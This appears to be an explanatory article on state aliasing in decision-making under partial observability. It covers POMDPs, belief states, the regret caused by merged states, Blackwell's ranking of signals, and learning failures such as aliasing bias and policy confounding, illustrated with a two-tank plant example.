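# Acting on summaries that make different situations look the same

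## What does it mean for two states to look the same to a decision-maker?

State aliasing occurs when two or more different situations give a decision-maker the same information. The decision-maker may be a person at a control panel, a robot or a piece of software. Because it has only that information to act on, it responds the same way in each situation, and a response that suits one may be wrong for another. Control engineers and artificial intelligence researchers have studied state aliasing since the 1960s, mostly under the heading of partial observability, which means that an agent's observations do not fully reveal its situation.

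In an invented example, a plant has two tanks, and its operator sees only the average of their temperatures, which is 70 °C. Three pairs of temperatures could have produced this average. The operator can keep the plant running or shut it down, and the cost of running it depends on which pair is the actual one.

| Tank temperatures (°C) | Average shown | Probability | Cost of running | Cost of shutting down |
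|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 70 | 70 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 65 and 75 | 70 | 0.45 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 and 100 | 70 | 0.05 | 100 | 10 |

Someone who could see both temperatures would shut the plant down when they are 40 and 100 and leave it running otherwise. The operator cannot follow that rule because they see 70 every time.

### States, summaries and cells

A state is everything about a situation that affects what an action will lead to. In the plant, the state is the pair of temperatures and does not include the colour of the tanks. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) formalises this requirement as the Markov property, which means that if you know the present state and the action, knowing earlier states does not improve a prediction of what comes next.

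An observation is the information the decision-maker receives about the state. The decision-maker often acts on a summary, which is an observation in reduced form, such as an average, a label or a shortened text. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take for each summary, or the probability of taking each action.

The function φ turns a state into its summary, so φ(65, 75) = 70. The cell of a summary is the set of all states with that summary. In the example, the cell of 70 has three members; in a real plant, it would contain every pair of temperatures that adds up to 140. Each state belongs to exactly one cell, and states that share a cell are called merged states.

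A policy cannot treat merged states differently. In state s, a policy π takes action a with probability π(a | φ(s)). If s₁ and s₂ lie in the same cell, then φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), so π(a | φ(s₁)) = π(a | φ(s₂)) for every action a. More skill, training or computing speed can change which policy the decision-maker uses, but the equality holds for every such policy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a treatment of learning systems with several agents, likewise concludes that an agent that knew the optimal policy perfectly still could not carry it out, because it could not tell which state it was in.

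Tossing a coin does not let the operator treat the two states differently. An operator who shuts down on heads is as likely to shut down at 40 and 100 as at 70 and 70. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness can still beat a fixed response, because it gives the agent a chance of choosing the good action, but how far chance and memory can help is a separate question.

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a line of five positions with the goal in the middle. The agent observes its distance from the goal but not which side it is on. It has to move right from the position just left of the goal and left from the position just right of it. Both positions give the same observation, so an agent with one fixed move per observation never reaches the goal from one of the two sides.

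Whether two states look the same depends on who is looking. A maintenance worker with a gauge on each tank has a different φ, which puts the example's three states in three separate cells. If the operator can hear a tank rattle at 100 °C, the sound is also part of the operator's summary, and the cell "70, no rattle" no longer contains the dangerous state. An analysis based only on the official display can therefore merge states that people on site can tell apart.

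### Where the difference goes missing

The same reading of 70 can come about in three ways, depending on how the plant is built.

Suppose the plant has a single probe, in a pipe where equal flows from the two tanks mix. The probe measures 70 in all three states, and nothing in the plant records the two tank temperatures separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, an early paper on the problem, has a similar case in which a robot can see only forward, but whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. Many ordinary instruments also give the same output for different states. An alarm that trips at 90 °C is silent at both 20 and 89, and a gauge that stops at 120 gives the same reading at 120 and 300. Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026), in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*,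 group threshold sensors, censored measurements and alarms together because each identifies only the region in which the hidden state lies.

Now suppose that each tank has its own thermometer and the panel shows only the average. The panel receives both temperatures, but averaging discards the difference between them. Counts ("two alarms active", whichever two they are), labels such as "normal", and rounding, which turns 69.6 and 70.4 into 70, also discard differences. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) writes this as two functions in sequence. An observation map o takes the state to a reading, a coarsening g turns the reading into a cruder one, and the summary is φ(s) = g(o(s)). In the plant, o gives the pair of temperatures and g averages them. A coarsening can merge states that the sensors distinguished, but it cannot separate states that the sensors had already merged, since equal inputs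 to g give equal outputs.

Designers often merge states in this way on purpose, to remove detail that a task does not need and make learning or planning easier. This is called state abstraction. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) points out that it generally turns a fully observable problem into a partially observable one, because an agent that receives the abstract state φ(s) instead of s no longer knows which state it is in.

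Information can also be lost later, in memory. An operator reads 40 and 100 off two gauges at eight in the morning and writes "average 70" in the log, which is all the colleague who takes over at noon has. The log merges whole histories, whereas the panel merged momentary readings. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with a function that decides which past experiences count as equivalent. Their example is the children's game of hot and cold, played on an endless grid. The agent hears only "warm" or "cold" after each move, and it can reach the goal in near-optimal time by reducing its entire past to one of eight directions of movement. Forgetting can therefore be harmless if the agent keeps the information it needs to act well. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) uses the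 same construction in general form, mapping histories to a smaller set so that each cell is a set of histories.

When a calculation or a memory merges two states, the information that distinguishes them was once in the system. Someone can change the panel to show both temperatures, or have the operator log them. The single probe in the pipe never measures the two temperatures separately, so that plant needs another instrument or some other evidence about the tanks. Since all three plants display 70, one has to trace the path from the tanks to the screen to find out which case applies.

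### The partially observable Markov decision process

The plant example involves one decision. The standard model for repeated decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, the world is in a state the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a reward and an observation. It aims to maximize its expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

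Kaelbling and colleagues write the model as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

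Without Ω and O, a POMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state. The two-tank plant is the smallest kind of POMDP, with one choice, no later states, and rewards that are the negatives of the costs.

The function O covers two different problems, which *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) separates. Several states may give the same reading, or a noisy sensor may give different readings in the same state. Repeated readings help with noise. If the tanks stay as they are, the mean of a hundred independent noisy readings is closer to the truth than a single reading. Repetition doesn't help when states share a reading, because the operator learns no more from a hundred perfect readings of 70 than from the first. If states share readings and there is no noise, O(s′, a, o) is 1 when o = φ(s′) and 0 otherwise.

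An agent with a memory can use more than its latest observation. Its history at time t is the sequence h = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) of everything it has observed and done, and a policy in a POMDP is in general a map from histories to probabilities of actions. Zvizdenco and colleagues' definition requires a strategy to make the same decision whenever the observed history is the same. The argument about cells therefore applies to histories as it does to readings. Memory can make the cells smaller, but the agent still cannot tell apart two courses of events that have produced the same history so far.

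Histories grow without end, so theorists replace them with the belief state, the probabilities of the possible states given everything observed and done so far. Kaelbling and colleagues update it by Bayes' rule. If b is the old belief, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient summary of the past, meaning that no further detail of the history would improve the agent's knowledge of the present state.

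One worked example has four squares in a row, with the goal at square 3. Squares 1, 2 and 4 look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts by assigning probability ⅓ to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It then moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started on square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so most of the probability on that square is eliminated, while most of the probability on square 1 moves to square 2. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736.

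The agent has become fairly confident that it is on square 4, even though the three squares gave the same observation throughout. In the formula, the factor O is the same for merged states, so the observation can rule out states in other cells but cannot shift the odds between merged ones. Those odds change only through the sum, which combines the agent's earlier belief with its knowledge of how actions change the world. The operator of the two tanks has taken no action yet and has no earlier readings. The reading of 70 has ruled out every pair of temperatures with a different average, and the belief state is the column of probabilities in the table (0.50, 0.45 and 0.05).

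### Origins of the terms

Bowyer's *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) lists Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) first among the field's classical papers. Other writers divide the credit differently. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites Åström for the result that belief states are enough to act on. Spaan and Vlassis cite Åström alongside work from the same year by Dynkin and Aoki, and Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues trace the foundations of the method to papers by Smallwood and Sondik from the 1970s.

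The usual source for the term "perceptual aliasing" is Whitehead and Ballard's *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), though they had already used it in a conference paper, *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learned to move coloured blocks. It tracked the scene through two markers, each attached to one object at a time. The markers supplied most of a 20-bit description, which was the only information available to the part of the program that chose actions. Two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same description if the markers sat on similar-looking parts of them. One arrangement could also produce several descriptions, depending on where the markers were.

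Whitehead and Ballard gave the name to any such overlap, harmful or not. Spaan and Vlassis, and *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, apply it only when the situations that look alike also require different actions. All three states of the plant are aliased with one another under the wider definition, but under the narrower one 70 and 70 is aliased with 40 and 100 and not with 65 and 75. The wider definition has the advantage of depending only on the summary. The narrower one also depends on the costs, so a change in the price of a shutdown could make aliased states harmless even though the display stayed the same. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) separates uncertainty about the physical state from the loss it may cause, because different hidden states may share a best action.

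## When does merging states cost anything, and how much?

The operator of the two tanks loses nothing by confusing 70 and 70 with 65 and 75, because the plant should keep running in both cases. According to Meng and colleagues, merging states causes no loss if and only if a single action is optimal in every state of the cell that has positive probability.

If 40 and 100 were impossible, the operator would choose correctly every time, despite having little idea which of the other two states was actual. In the plant as it is, the operator is 95% sure that running is right, and the whole loss comes from the 5% chance that it is wrong.

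To measure the loss, let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s, including its later consequences. Someone who knows the state can pick the cheapest action in each one. Someone who sees only the summary has to pick one action for the whole cell, and the best choice is the one with the lowest average cost. The difference between the two is the irreducible regret:

D = minₐ E[c(s, a)] − E[minₐ c(s, a)]

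E is the average over the states in the cell, weighted by their probabilities given the summary. D cannot be negative, because no action can do better in a state than the best action for that state. It is zero when one action is best, or tied for best, in every possible state, which is the criterion above. In a single decision, choosing at random cannot reduce D, because the expected cost of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' expected costs, which is never below the lowest of them.

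### The formula for two actions

With two actions, only the difference between their costs matters. In the plant, let δ(s) be the cost of running minus the cost of shutting down, so running is better when δ(s) is negative. The difference is −10 at 70 and 70, −10 at 65 and 75, and +90 at 40 and 100.

The derivation in Meng and colleagues uses the fact that the smaller of two numbers u and v is ½(u + v − |u − v|). Let u be the cost of running and v the cost of shutting down. The operator compares average costs, so the first term of D is ½(E u + E v − |E δ|). Someone who knows the state makes the comparison in each state and pays ½(E u + E v − E|δ|) on average. Subtracting the second from the first gives

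D = ½(E|δ| − |E δ|)

If δ has the same sign in every possible state, the two averages are equal and D is zero. If the signs differ, positive and negative values partly cancel in E δ but not in E|δ|, so D is positive.

For the plant, E δ = 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 90 = −5 and E|δ| = 9.5 + 4.5 = 14, so the regret is ½(14 − 5) = 4.5. Comparing average costs directly gives the same result. Running costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average and shutting down costs 10, so the best policy is to run. With both temperatures on display, the operator would shut down only when they read 40 and 100, at an average cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is 4.5 less than the average cost of always running.

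This figure is an average over many occasions when the panel shows 70. On 95 out of 100 of them the operator loses nothing, and on the other five the operator pays 90 more than necessary. The average is also the most the owner should pay per decision for a panel that shows both temperatures.

### How the loss changes with the probability of danger

Let p be the probability that the temperatures are 40 and 100. The average loss is then 100p from running, 10 from shutting down, and 10p for someone who knows the temperatures.

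| Probability of 40 and 100 | Running | Shutting down | Knowing both temperatures | Best choice on seeing 70 | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | run | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | run | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | run | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | either | 9 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 10 | 2 | shut down | 8 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 5 | shut down | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | shut down | 0 |

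When p is below 0.1, the best choice is to run the plant, and the regret is 90p, from the dangerous occasions. When p is above 0.1, the best choice is to shut it down, and the regret is 10(1 − p), from unnecessary shutdowns. The regret peaks at p = 0.1, so knowing the temperatures would help most there, even though both actions have the same average loss.

The calculation treats a rare large loss and a frequent small one as interchangeable. An operator who must avoid the loss of 100, however unlikely, would shut down whenever p is above zero, because shutting down is safe in all three states.

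### A lower bound for any number of actions

An analyst may not know every cost and probability in a cell. Meng and colleagues show that two conflicting groups of states are enough to guarantee a minimum loss. Suppose that one action is best throughout the first group, which has probability p₁, and beats every alternative there by at least Δ₁. A different action is best throughout the second group, with probability p₂ and a margin of at least Δ₂. Whatever the decision-maker does is wrong in at least one of the groups, so

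D ≥ min(p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂)

In the plant example, this bound is min(0.95 × 10, 0.05 × 90) = 4.5, which equals the regret. The bound is exact when there are only two actions, the margin is constant within each group, and the choice of action makes no difference in any state outside the groups.

Otherwise the true loss can be larger. For example, if three equally likely states each require a different action and any mistake carries a penalty of 1, every action is wrong two times out of three. The regret is therefore ⅔, but the bound uses only two of the states and gives ⅓.

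### A simulation with known physics

Meng and colleagues also measured the loss in a simulated physical system. An object has an orientation in three dimensions, but the decision-maker sees only positions in a plane. Two orientations that are mirror images across that plane produce identical histories and are equally likely. The decision-maker chooses between two programs of future movements, and its loss is the squared distance between the object's final position and a goal. It has an exact model of the physics and calculates the best choice exactly, so none of the loss comes from poor learning.

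The researchers combined 1,536 histories with 25 goals to give 38,400 decisions. By design, half of these involved a history with two possible orientations. In 27% of the ambiguous decisions, the two orientations required opposite programs. In the other 73%, the same program was best for both, so the ambiguity caused no regret. A second set of decisions under altered conditions gave 30% and 70%. In the unambiguous half, an extra rotation had revealed the orientation, and the regret was zero.

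The average regret was 0.33 per decision, about 0.1% of the total cost, which averaged 325 even when the orientation was fully known. Where the orientations conflicted, the average regret was 2.46 and the largest was 10.56. The researchers chose the goals and the share of ambiguous histories, so these percentages don't indicate how common such conflicts are elsewhere. They do show that the same hidden difference can raise the cost for one goal and not for another.

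Another demonstration uses the physics simulator MuJoCo to produce two scenes whose images are identical in every pixel. The objects move at different velocities, and the two scenes require opposite actions.

### Why average outcomes can mislead

A decision-maker who cannot see the state can pick the wrong action by choosing the one whose average outcome is closest to the goal. Suppose one action always moves an object to position 0, while another moves it to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both lead to 0 on average. If the loss is the squared distance from the goal, the second action's expected loss is exactly 1 higher, wherever the goal is. This is because the expected squared distance is the squared distance from the average outcome to the goal, plus the variance of the outcome. If the two actions swapped outcomes, the best action would change but the averages would not, so the averages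 alone cannot identify the best action.

In the simulation, a policy that used only averages differed from the best available choice in 0.61% of decisions. This added 0.0028 to the average cost, far less than the 0.33 added by not knowing the orientation.

Meng and colleagues prove that three numbers per history are enough to choose the better of two actions for every goal in the plane. Two are the differences between the actions' average outcomes along each axis. The third is the difference between the average squared distances of their outcomes from the origin, which also reflects the spread. The proof depends on the loss being the squared distance from the goal. If the loss is the fourth power of that distance, two histories can share all three numbers and still require opposite actions, because the fourth power gives large misses more weight than the square does.

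A learning system also has to estimate these numbers from data. After training on 6,912 histories, the estimator that included the spread lost 0.128 per decision compared with the best available choice, while the one that used only averages lost 0.092. The estimates of spread may have been too noisy to help. A compromise that gave the spread less weight lost 0.080, although averages alone did best under the altered conditions. With the compromise, the irreducible regret made up about four fifths of the gap between the learned policy and full knowledge. A test on 321 partly masked radar images of ships found no statistically clear difference between the three-number method and averages alone.

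### Comparing two imperfect sources

Irreducible regret compares a summary with full knowledge, but an engineer usually chooses between two imperfect sources of information. Suppose the operator of the two tanks also has an alarm that sounds with probability 0.9 when the tanks are at 40 and 100, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. When it sounds, the probability of danger rises from 0.05 to 0.32, above the threshold of 0.1, so the operator shuts the plant down. When it is silent, the probability falls to 0.006 and the operator runs the plant. The alarm lowers the average cost from 5 to 1.9.

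If a faulty relay loses half of the alarm's signals at random, the average cost rises to 3.45, which is higher than with a good relay but still lower than with no alarm.

Statisticians call the second signal a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first by a process, random or not, that does not depend on the state. The averaging panel's display is a garbling that involves no randomness, since the panel calculates it directly from the two temperatures.

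*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that connects garbling with the value of information. For a finite number of states, signal B is a garbling of signal A if and only if A is at least as valuable as B in every decision problem, whatever the available actions, the payoffs and the prior probabilities of the states. A signal's value is the expected payoff from using it in the best way.

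One direction has a short proof. Suppose B is a garbling of A. A decision-maker who has A can apply the random process that turns A into B and then follow the best policy for B, which gives the same expected payoff as having B. For example, an operator with a good relay could ignore half the alarms at random, for an expected loss of 3.45, but has no reason to. The best policy for A does at least as well as the best policy for B, so a single decision-maker never gains, in expectation, from a degraded signal.

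The other direction is harder to prove. If B is not a garbling of A, B must be more valuable than A for some decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this only for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence and removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

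The theorem also applies when several agents combine what they know. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, use it to analyse groups of language models that answer questions by voting or debate. The group's answer depends only on the information the models hold separately, so it is a garbling of their pooled information. The pooled information therefore sets an upper limit on how well voting and debate can do, but nobody can usually inspect it. As a substitute, the researchers multiply the probabilities the models assign to each answer. This method is exact only if the models' information is independent given the correct answer, but it still did better than voting and debate on six question-answering benchmarks.

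### When more information has no value, or no clear rank

An informative signal can be useless for a particular decision. In an exercise from Liang, two states are equally likely, the decision-maker has to name the right one, and each reading is correct with probability ¾. A second independent reading does not raise the chance of a right answer above ¾. If it agrees with the first, the answer stays the same. If it disagrees, the two states are equally likely again, so keeping the first answer is as good as switching. Discarding the second reading merges only histories that share an optimal action, so by the zero-loss criterion it causes no loss.

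For two actions, Meng and colleagues calculate the exact loss from replacing a signal with a cruder one. Each reading of the finer signal favours one action by some margin, which they multiply by the probability of the reading. Within each group of readings that the cruder signal merges, they add up the weighted margins for each action separately. The loss from the group is the smaller of the two sums. For example, disconnecting the 90% alarm merges "alarm" with "silence". The weighted margin is 3.1 for shutting down, from "alarm", and 8.1 for running, from "silence". The loss is therefore 3.1, which is the rise in average cost from 1.9 to 5.

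Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked, as Kim and Obara (2026) point out in *Weighted Garbling*. One such pair is the 90% alarm and an alarm that is always right when it works but is visibly out of order at random half the time. Adding noise to the first cannot produce the second, because noise cannot create certainty. The second cannot reproduce the first either, because guessing during the outages makes it right only 75% of the time overall.

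Which of the two is better depends on the costs. In the plant, the 90% alarm reduces the average cost to 1.9, and the perfect but unreliable alarm reduces it to 2.75. If a shutdown cost 50 instead of 10, it would be justified only when the probability of danger was at least 0.5. The 90% alarm raises that probability only to 0.32, so the alarm would be useless, while the perfect but unreliable alarm would still reduce the average cost from 5 to 3.75.

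Kim and Obara propose a looser ranking, in which one signal ranks above another if it guarantees at least a fixed fraction of the other's value in every decision problem. The unreliable perfect alarm always provides at least 62.5% of the value of the 90% alarm. The 90% alarm guarantees no minimum fraction of the unreliable perfect alarm's value, as the expensive shutdown example shows.

### What the theorem assumes

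The process that degrades the signal must not depend on the state. If the relay failed only when a tank reached 100 °C, its failures would carry information, and the operator might learn more from the faulty relay than from the good one. The theorem leaves out the price of the signal and the time it takes to read. It concerns expected payoffs, so a better signal can still lead to a worse action on a particular day. It also covers only a single decision-maker. When two parties have different aims, more information can leave one of them worse off.

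A further assumption is that the decision-maker chooses the best action for each signal. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows what can happen when a fixed rule determines the action instead. Suppose a regulation requires a shutdown whenever the probability of 40 and 100 reaches 0.06, although the costs justify one only at 0.1. With no signal beyond the average, the probability is 0.05, the plant runs, and the average cost is 5. A weak new signal moves the probability to 0.04 or 0.06, equally often. In the first case the plant runs at an average cost of 4, and in the second the rule forces a shutdown at a cost of 10, so the overall average rises to 7. An operator who was free to choose would run the plant in both cases, and the average cost would stay at 5.

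Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, under a rule that acts on probabilities, more informative data never do harm if and only if the graph of expected cost against the probability of danger is concave. A graph is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. The regulation's graph is not concave, because the line from 4 (at 0.04) to 10 (at 0.06) passes through 7 at 0.05, where the graph is at 5. If the rule always picks the best action, the graph is concave and Blackwell's result holds.

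### Doing without a known prior

The value of a signal in Blackwell's theorem depends on prior probabilities, such as the 0.05 for 40 and 100, and an operator may not know them. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) covers a cautious decision-maker who has a set of possible priors and judges each action by the prior under which it does worst. Blackwell's ordering still holds for this decision-maker if all the priors predict the same signal frequencies.

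In *Prior-Free Blackwell*, Rosenthal (2025) removes the prior. The decision-maker knows how likely each signal is in each state but not how often each state occurs. It observes the long-run frequency of every signal, works out which state frequencies could have produced what it observed, and judges each action by its worst expected payoff across those state frequencies.

Let the matrix E give the probability of each signal in each state, and let μ be the unknown frequencies of the states. The decision-maker observes Eμ. Source E is at least as good as source E′ in every such decision problem if and only if the null space of E lies within that of E′. This means that any two sets of state frequencies that produce the same signal frequencies under E also do so under E′. Equivalently, E′ = ΓE for some matrix Γ. Blackwell's condition also requires Γ to be a garbling, with no negative entries and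 with columns that each add up to 1. Rosenthal's ranking therefore keeps all of Blackwell's comparisons and adds others.

Blackwell ranks a perfect alarm above the 90% alarm, but Rosenthal ranks them as equal because a long record from either one is enough to work out how often danger occurs. If danger occurs on a fraction p of days, the 90% alarm sounds on a fraction 0.1 + 0.8p of all days. If it sounds on 14% of days over a long record, then p is 0.05.

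Rosenthal's decision-maker makes one choice for the whole population of cases, such as whether to treat everyone or whether to run the plant all year. An operator who has to decide today from one reading still needs to know which state the plant is in. The averaging panel fails even at the easier task of making one choice for all cases, because a record of nothing but 70s is compatible with every possible frequency of danger.

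## Why is the harmful action repeated instead of corrected?

The operator who runs the plant at every reading of 70 overpays by 90 on five occasions out of a hundred. Experience often fails to correct the policy, even though the losses are plain afterwards, because the decision-maker is consistent in two ways.

The program always takes the same action when given the same summary. Many learning programs are designed to behave this way. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action works, generally ends with a policy that doesn't involve chance or change over time.

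A system's predictions may also be consistent with one another and still lead to the wrong choice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a survey of 163 works on programs that predict the results of actions. It traces errors through six stages, from data to feedback, and places state aliasing in the second, where a system turns its observations into an internal picture of the world. As in the plant, the system can lose a distinction between states in its sensors, processing or memory. In the survey's hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. It predicts a clear path and its planner chooses that path, so the plan fits the prediction, but both start from the wrong state.

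These errors differ from slips because they are consistent. Suppose another operator sees both temperatures but presses the wrong button at random 5% of the time. That operator's average loss is 1.2, compared with 5 for an operator who sees only the average temperature but never presses the wrong button by accident. If the tanks stay at 40 and 100 for three decisions in a row, the operator who sees only the average gets all three wrong every time, while the one who sees both temperatures does so in about one in 8,000 such episodes.

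Random errors in amounts also partly cancel. A worker who adds a litre of coolant too much or too little at random is typically off by about 10 litres in total after 100 fills. If a misleading gauge makes the worker add a litre too much every time, the total error is 100 litres.

### What a learner records for merged states

A learner that sees only the summary keeps one estimate per action for the whole cell. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, defines this estimate as an average weighted by visits:

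Q(z, a) = Σₛ w(s) Q(s, a), with w(s) = d(s) / Σₛ′ d(s′)

The sums cover the states in cell z. Q(s, a) is the expected long-run result of taking action a in state s, and d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s under its current policy.

Suppose the two tanks are at 40 and 100 on 1% of occasions during training. Running costs 100 on those occasions and nothing on the others, so the learner records an average cost of 1. Shutting down costs 10, so the learner decides to run. Later the plant ages and the share of dangerous occasions rises to 20%. Running now costs 20 on average, twice as much as shutting down, but the recorded cost is still 1.

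The old policy persists until the new data outweigh the old. If the learner averages all its results equally and has already done 1,000 training runs, it needs about 900 more before the average passes 10. Over those 900 runs, the plant loses about 9,000 more than if it had shut down each time.

Many programs give recent results more weight. If each new result moves the estimate 1% of the way towards that result, the expected estimate passes 10 after 64 runs. If each result moves it 10% of the way, the program learns faster, but a single accident under the original conditions raises the estimate from 1 to 10.9, and the program stops running a plant that it should run.

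Once an agent always shuts down, it may never run again. Shutting down costs 10 in all three states, so the agent never learns what running would have cost. A learner that averages all its results equally can also get stuck this way early on. If there is danger 1% of the time, it has about a 9% chance of an accident in its first nine runs, and any such accident pushes its average cost of running above 10.

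More data have changed which states the learner gets wrong, but it still makes mistakes even when it tracks the new conditions perfectly. Once its estimate reaches 20, it shuts the plant down whenever the summary is 70, which is wrong in the 80% of cases when the tanks are safe.

In problems with many steps, the agent's actions affect how often it visits each state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives conditions under which Q-learning settles on fixed estimates even though its summary merges states. The agent must explore in a way that produces stable long-run visit frequencies and make its corrections gradually smaller. According to *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021), the final estimates depend on how often each hidden state occurs during exploration. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) tests a variant of the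 method on a problem with four states and two observations. The estimates converged to the theoretical limit, which depends on the exploration policy, so stable estimates are not evidence that the agent has found the right action.

### Wrong values at doors the agent can see

Merging two states can also distort an agent's choices in states that it identifies correctly. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) demonstrate this in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* with a modified version of the Tiger problem, a standard test from a paper by Kaelbling and colleagues.

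Of two labelled doors, the left leads to a room with a treasure and the right to a room with a tiger. An agent in front of a door can enter or switch to the other door. Once inside, it can never leave, and because both rooms are dark, it observes only "Dark". It receives a reward of 1 at every step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger room, whatever it does. It is equally likely to start at either door or in either room.

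Under a policy that always enters, the value of an observation is the expected total reward from then on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

| Observation | True value | Learned value | True value if γ = 0.9 | Learned value if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | γ/(1 − γ) | γ/(2(1 − γ)) | 9 | 4.5 |
| Right | 0 | γ/(2(1 − γ)) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Dark | 1/(2(1 − γ)) | 1/(2(1 − γ)) | 5 | 5 |

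The learned values come from one-step learning, which sets an observation's value to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. Entering by either door gives no immediate reward and leads to the observation "Dark". "Dark" is worth 5 on average, so each door gets a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The distance between the true and learned values, which Lambrechts and colleagues call the aliasing bias, is 4.5 at each door.

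Merging the rooms doesn't limit how well an agent can act, because no action inside them makes any difference. An agent could act optimally on its latest observation alone, by entering at the left door and swapping at the right. The merging does harm during learning. At the right door, swapping and then entering is actually worth 8.1 and entering at once is worth 0, but the learned values are 4.05 for swapping and 4.5 for entering. An agent that uses these values to improve its policy therefore keeps entering the room with the tiger. Further training on the same policy doesn't change the values, because each one already agrees exactly with the ones that follow it.

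*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) explains that the error arises because one-step learning finds the correct values for a different problem, in which the merged states are replaced by their average, weighted by how often each is visited. A learner that instead waits for the complete outcome after each door and averages those totals would get 9 and 0. Disagreement between the two methods can serve as a test for merged states.

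More training does not remove the bias. Lambrechts and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of the learned values that is a sum of several terms. One term falls in proportion to K^(−1/4), where K is the number of updates, but the aliasing term does not depend on K. It grows with the gap between the probabilities of the hidden state based on the agent's summary and those based on its full history.

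The aliasing term disappears if the critic, the part of the program that estimates values, has access to the true state during training. A simulator can often provide that state. The agent still acts on the summary alone, but it no longer learns false values for the doors. The proof covers simple linear estimators and a fixed summary, and giving the critic the true state may increase another error term.

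### How habits make a poor cue look reliable

In the Tiger problem, the designer decides what the agent can see. An agent can also merge states itself by learning to ignore information that its own habits have made redundant. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the underlying effect policy confounding.

One example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead. On its usual routes, it always needed to make copies when it was in the printer room, so it had stopped taking the request into account there.

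Formally, a policy confounds a summary if the summary predicts a different reward or next summary for the states the policy visits than for all the states that share the summary. The summary's predictions can still be perfectly accurate as long as the agent keeps following that policy.

Suau and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. In each one they trained agents in the original version and then evaluated them in a version that forced them off their usual path:

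- **Frozen T-Maze:** The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes a different path for each colour, so its location is enough to identify the goal. In the evaluation, ice pushes it from one path to the other.
- **Key2Door:** The agent must collect a key and then open a door at the far end of a corridor. In training it always has the key by the time it nears the door. In the evaluation it starts near the door without the key.
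- **Diversion:** The agent can see both its row and its column, but its usual route never leaves the top row, so it can ignore the row. In the evaluation, a diversion sends it to the bottom row.

One experiment compared two standard learning algorithms, averaging the results over ten runs. PPO learns only from what its current policy does, while DQN also reuses stored experience from earlier policies. In all three worlds, PPO's performance in the evaluation versions improved at first, then fell as the agent settled on a route. DQN performed optimally in both versions long after it had settled.

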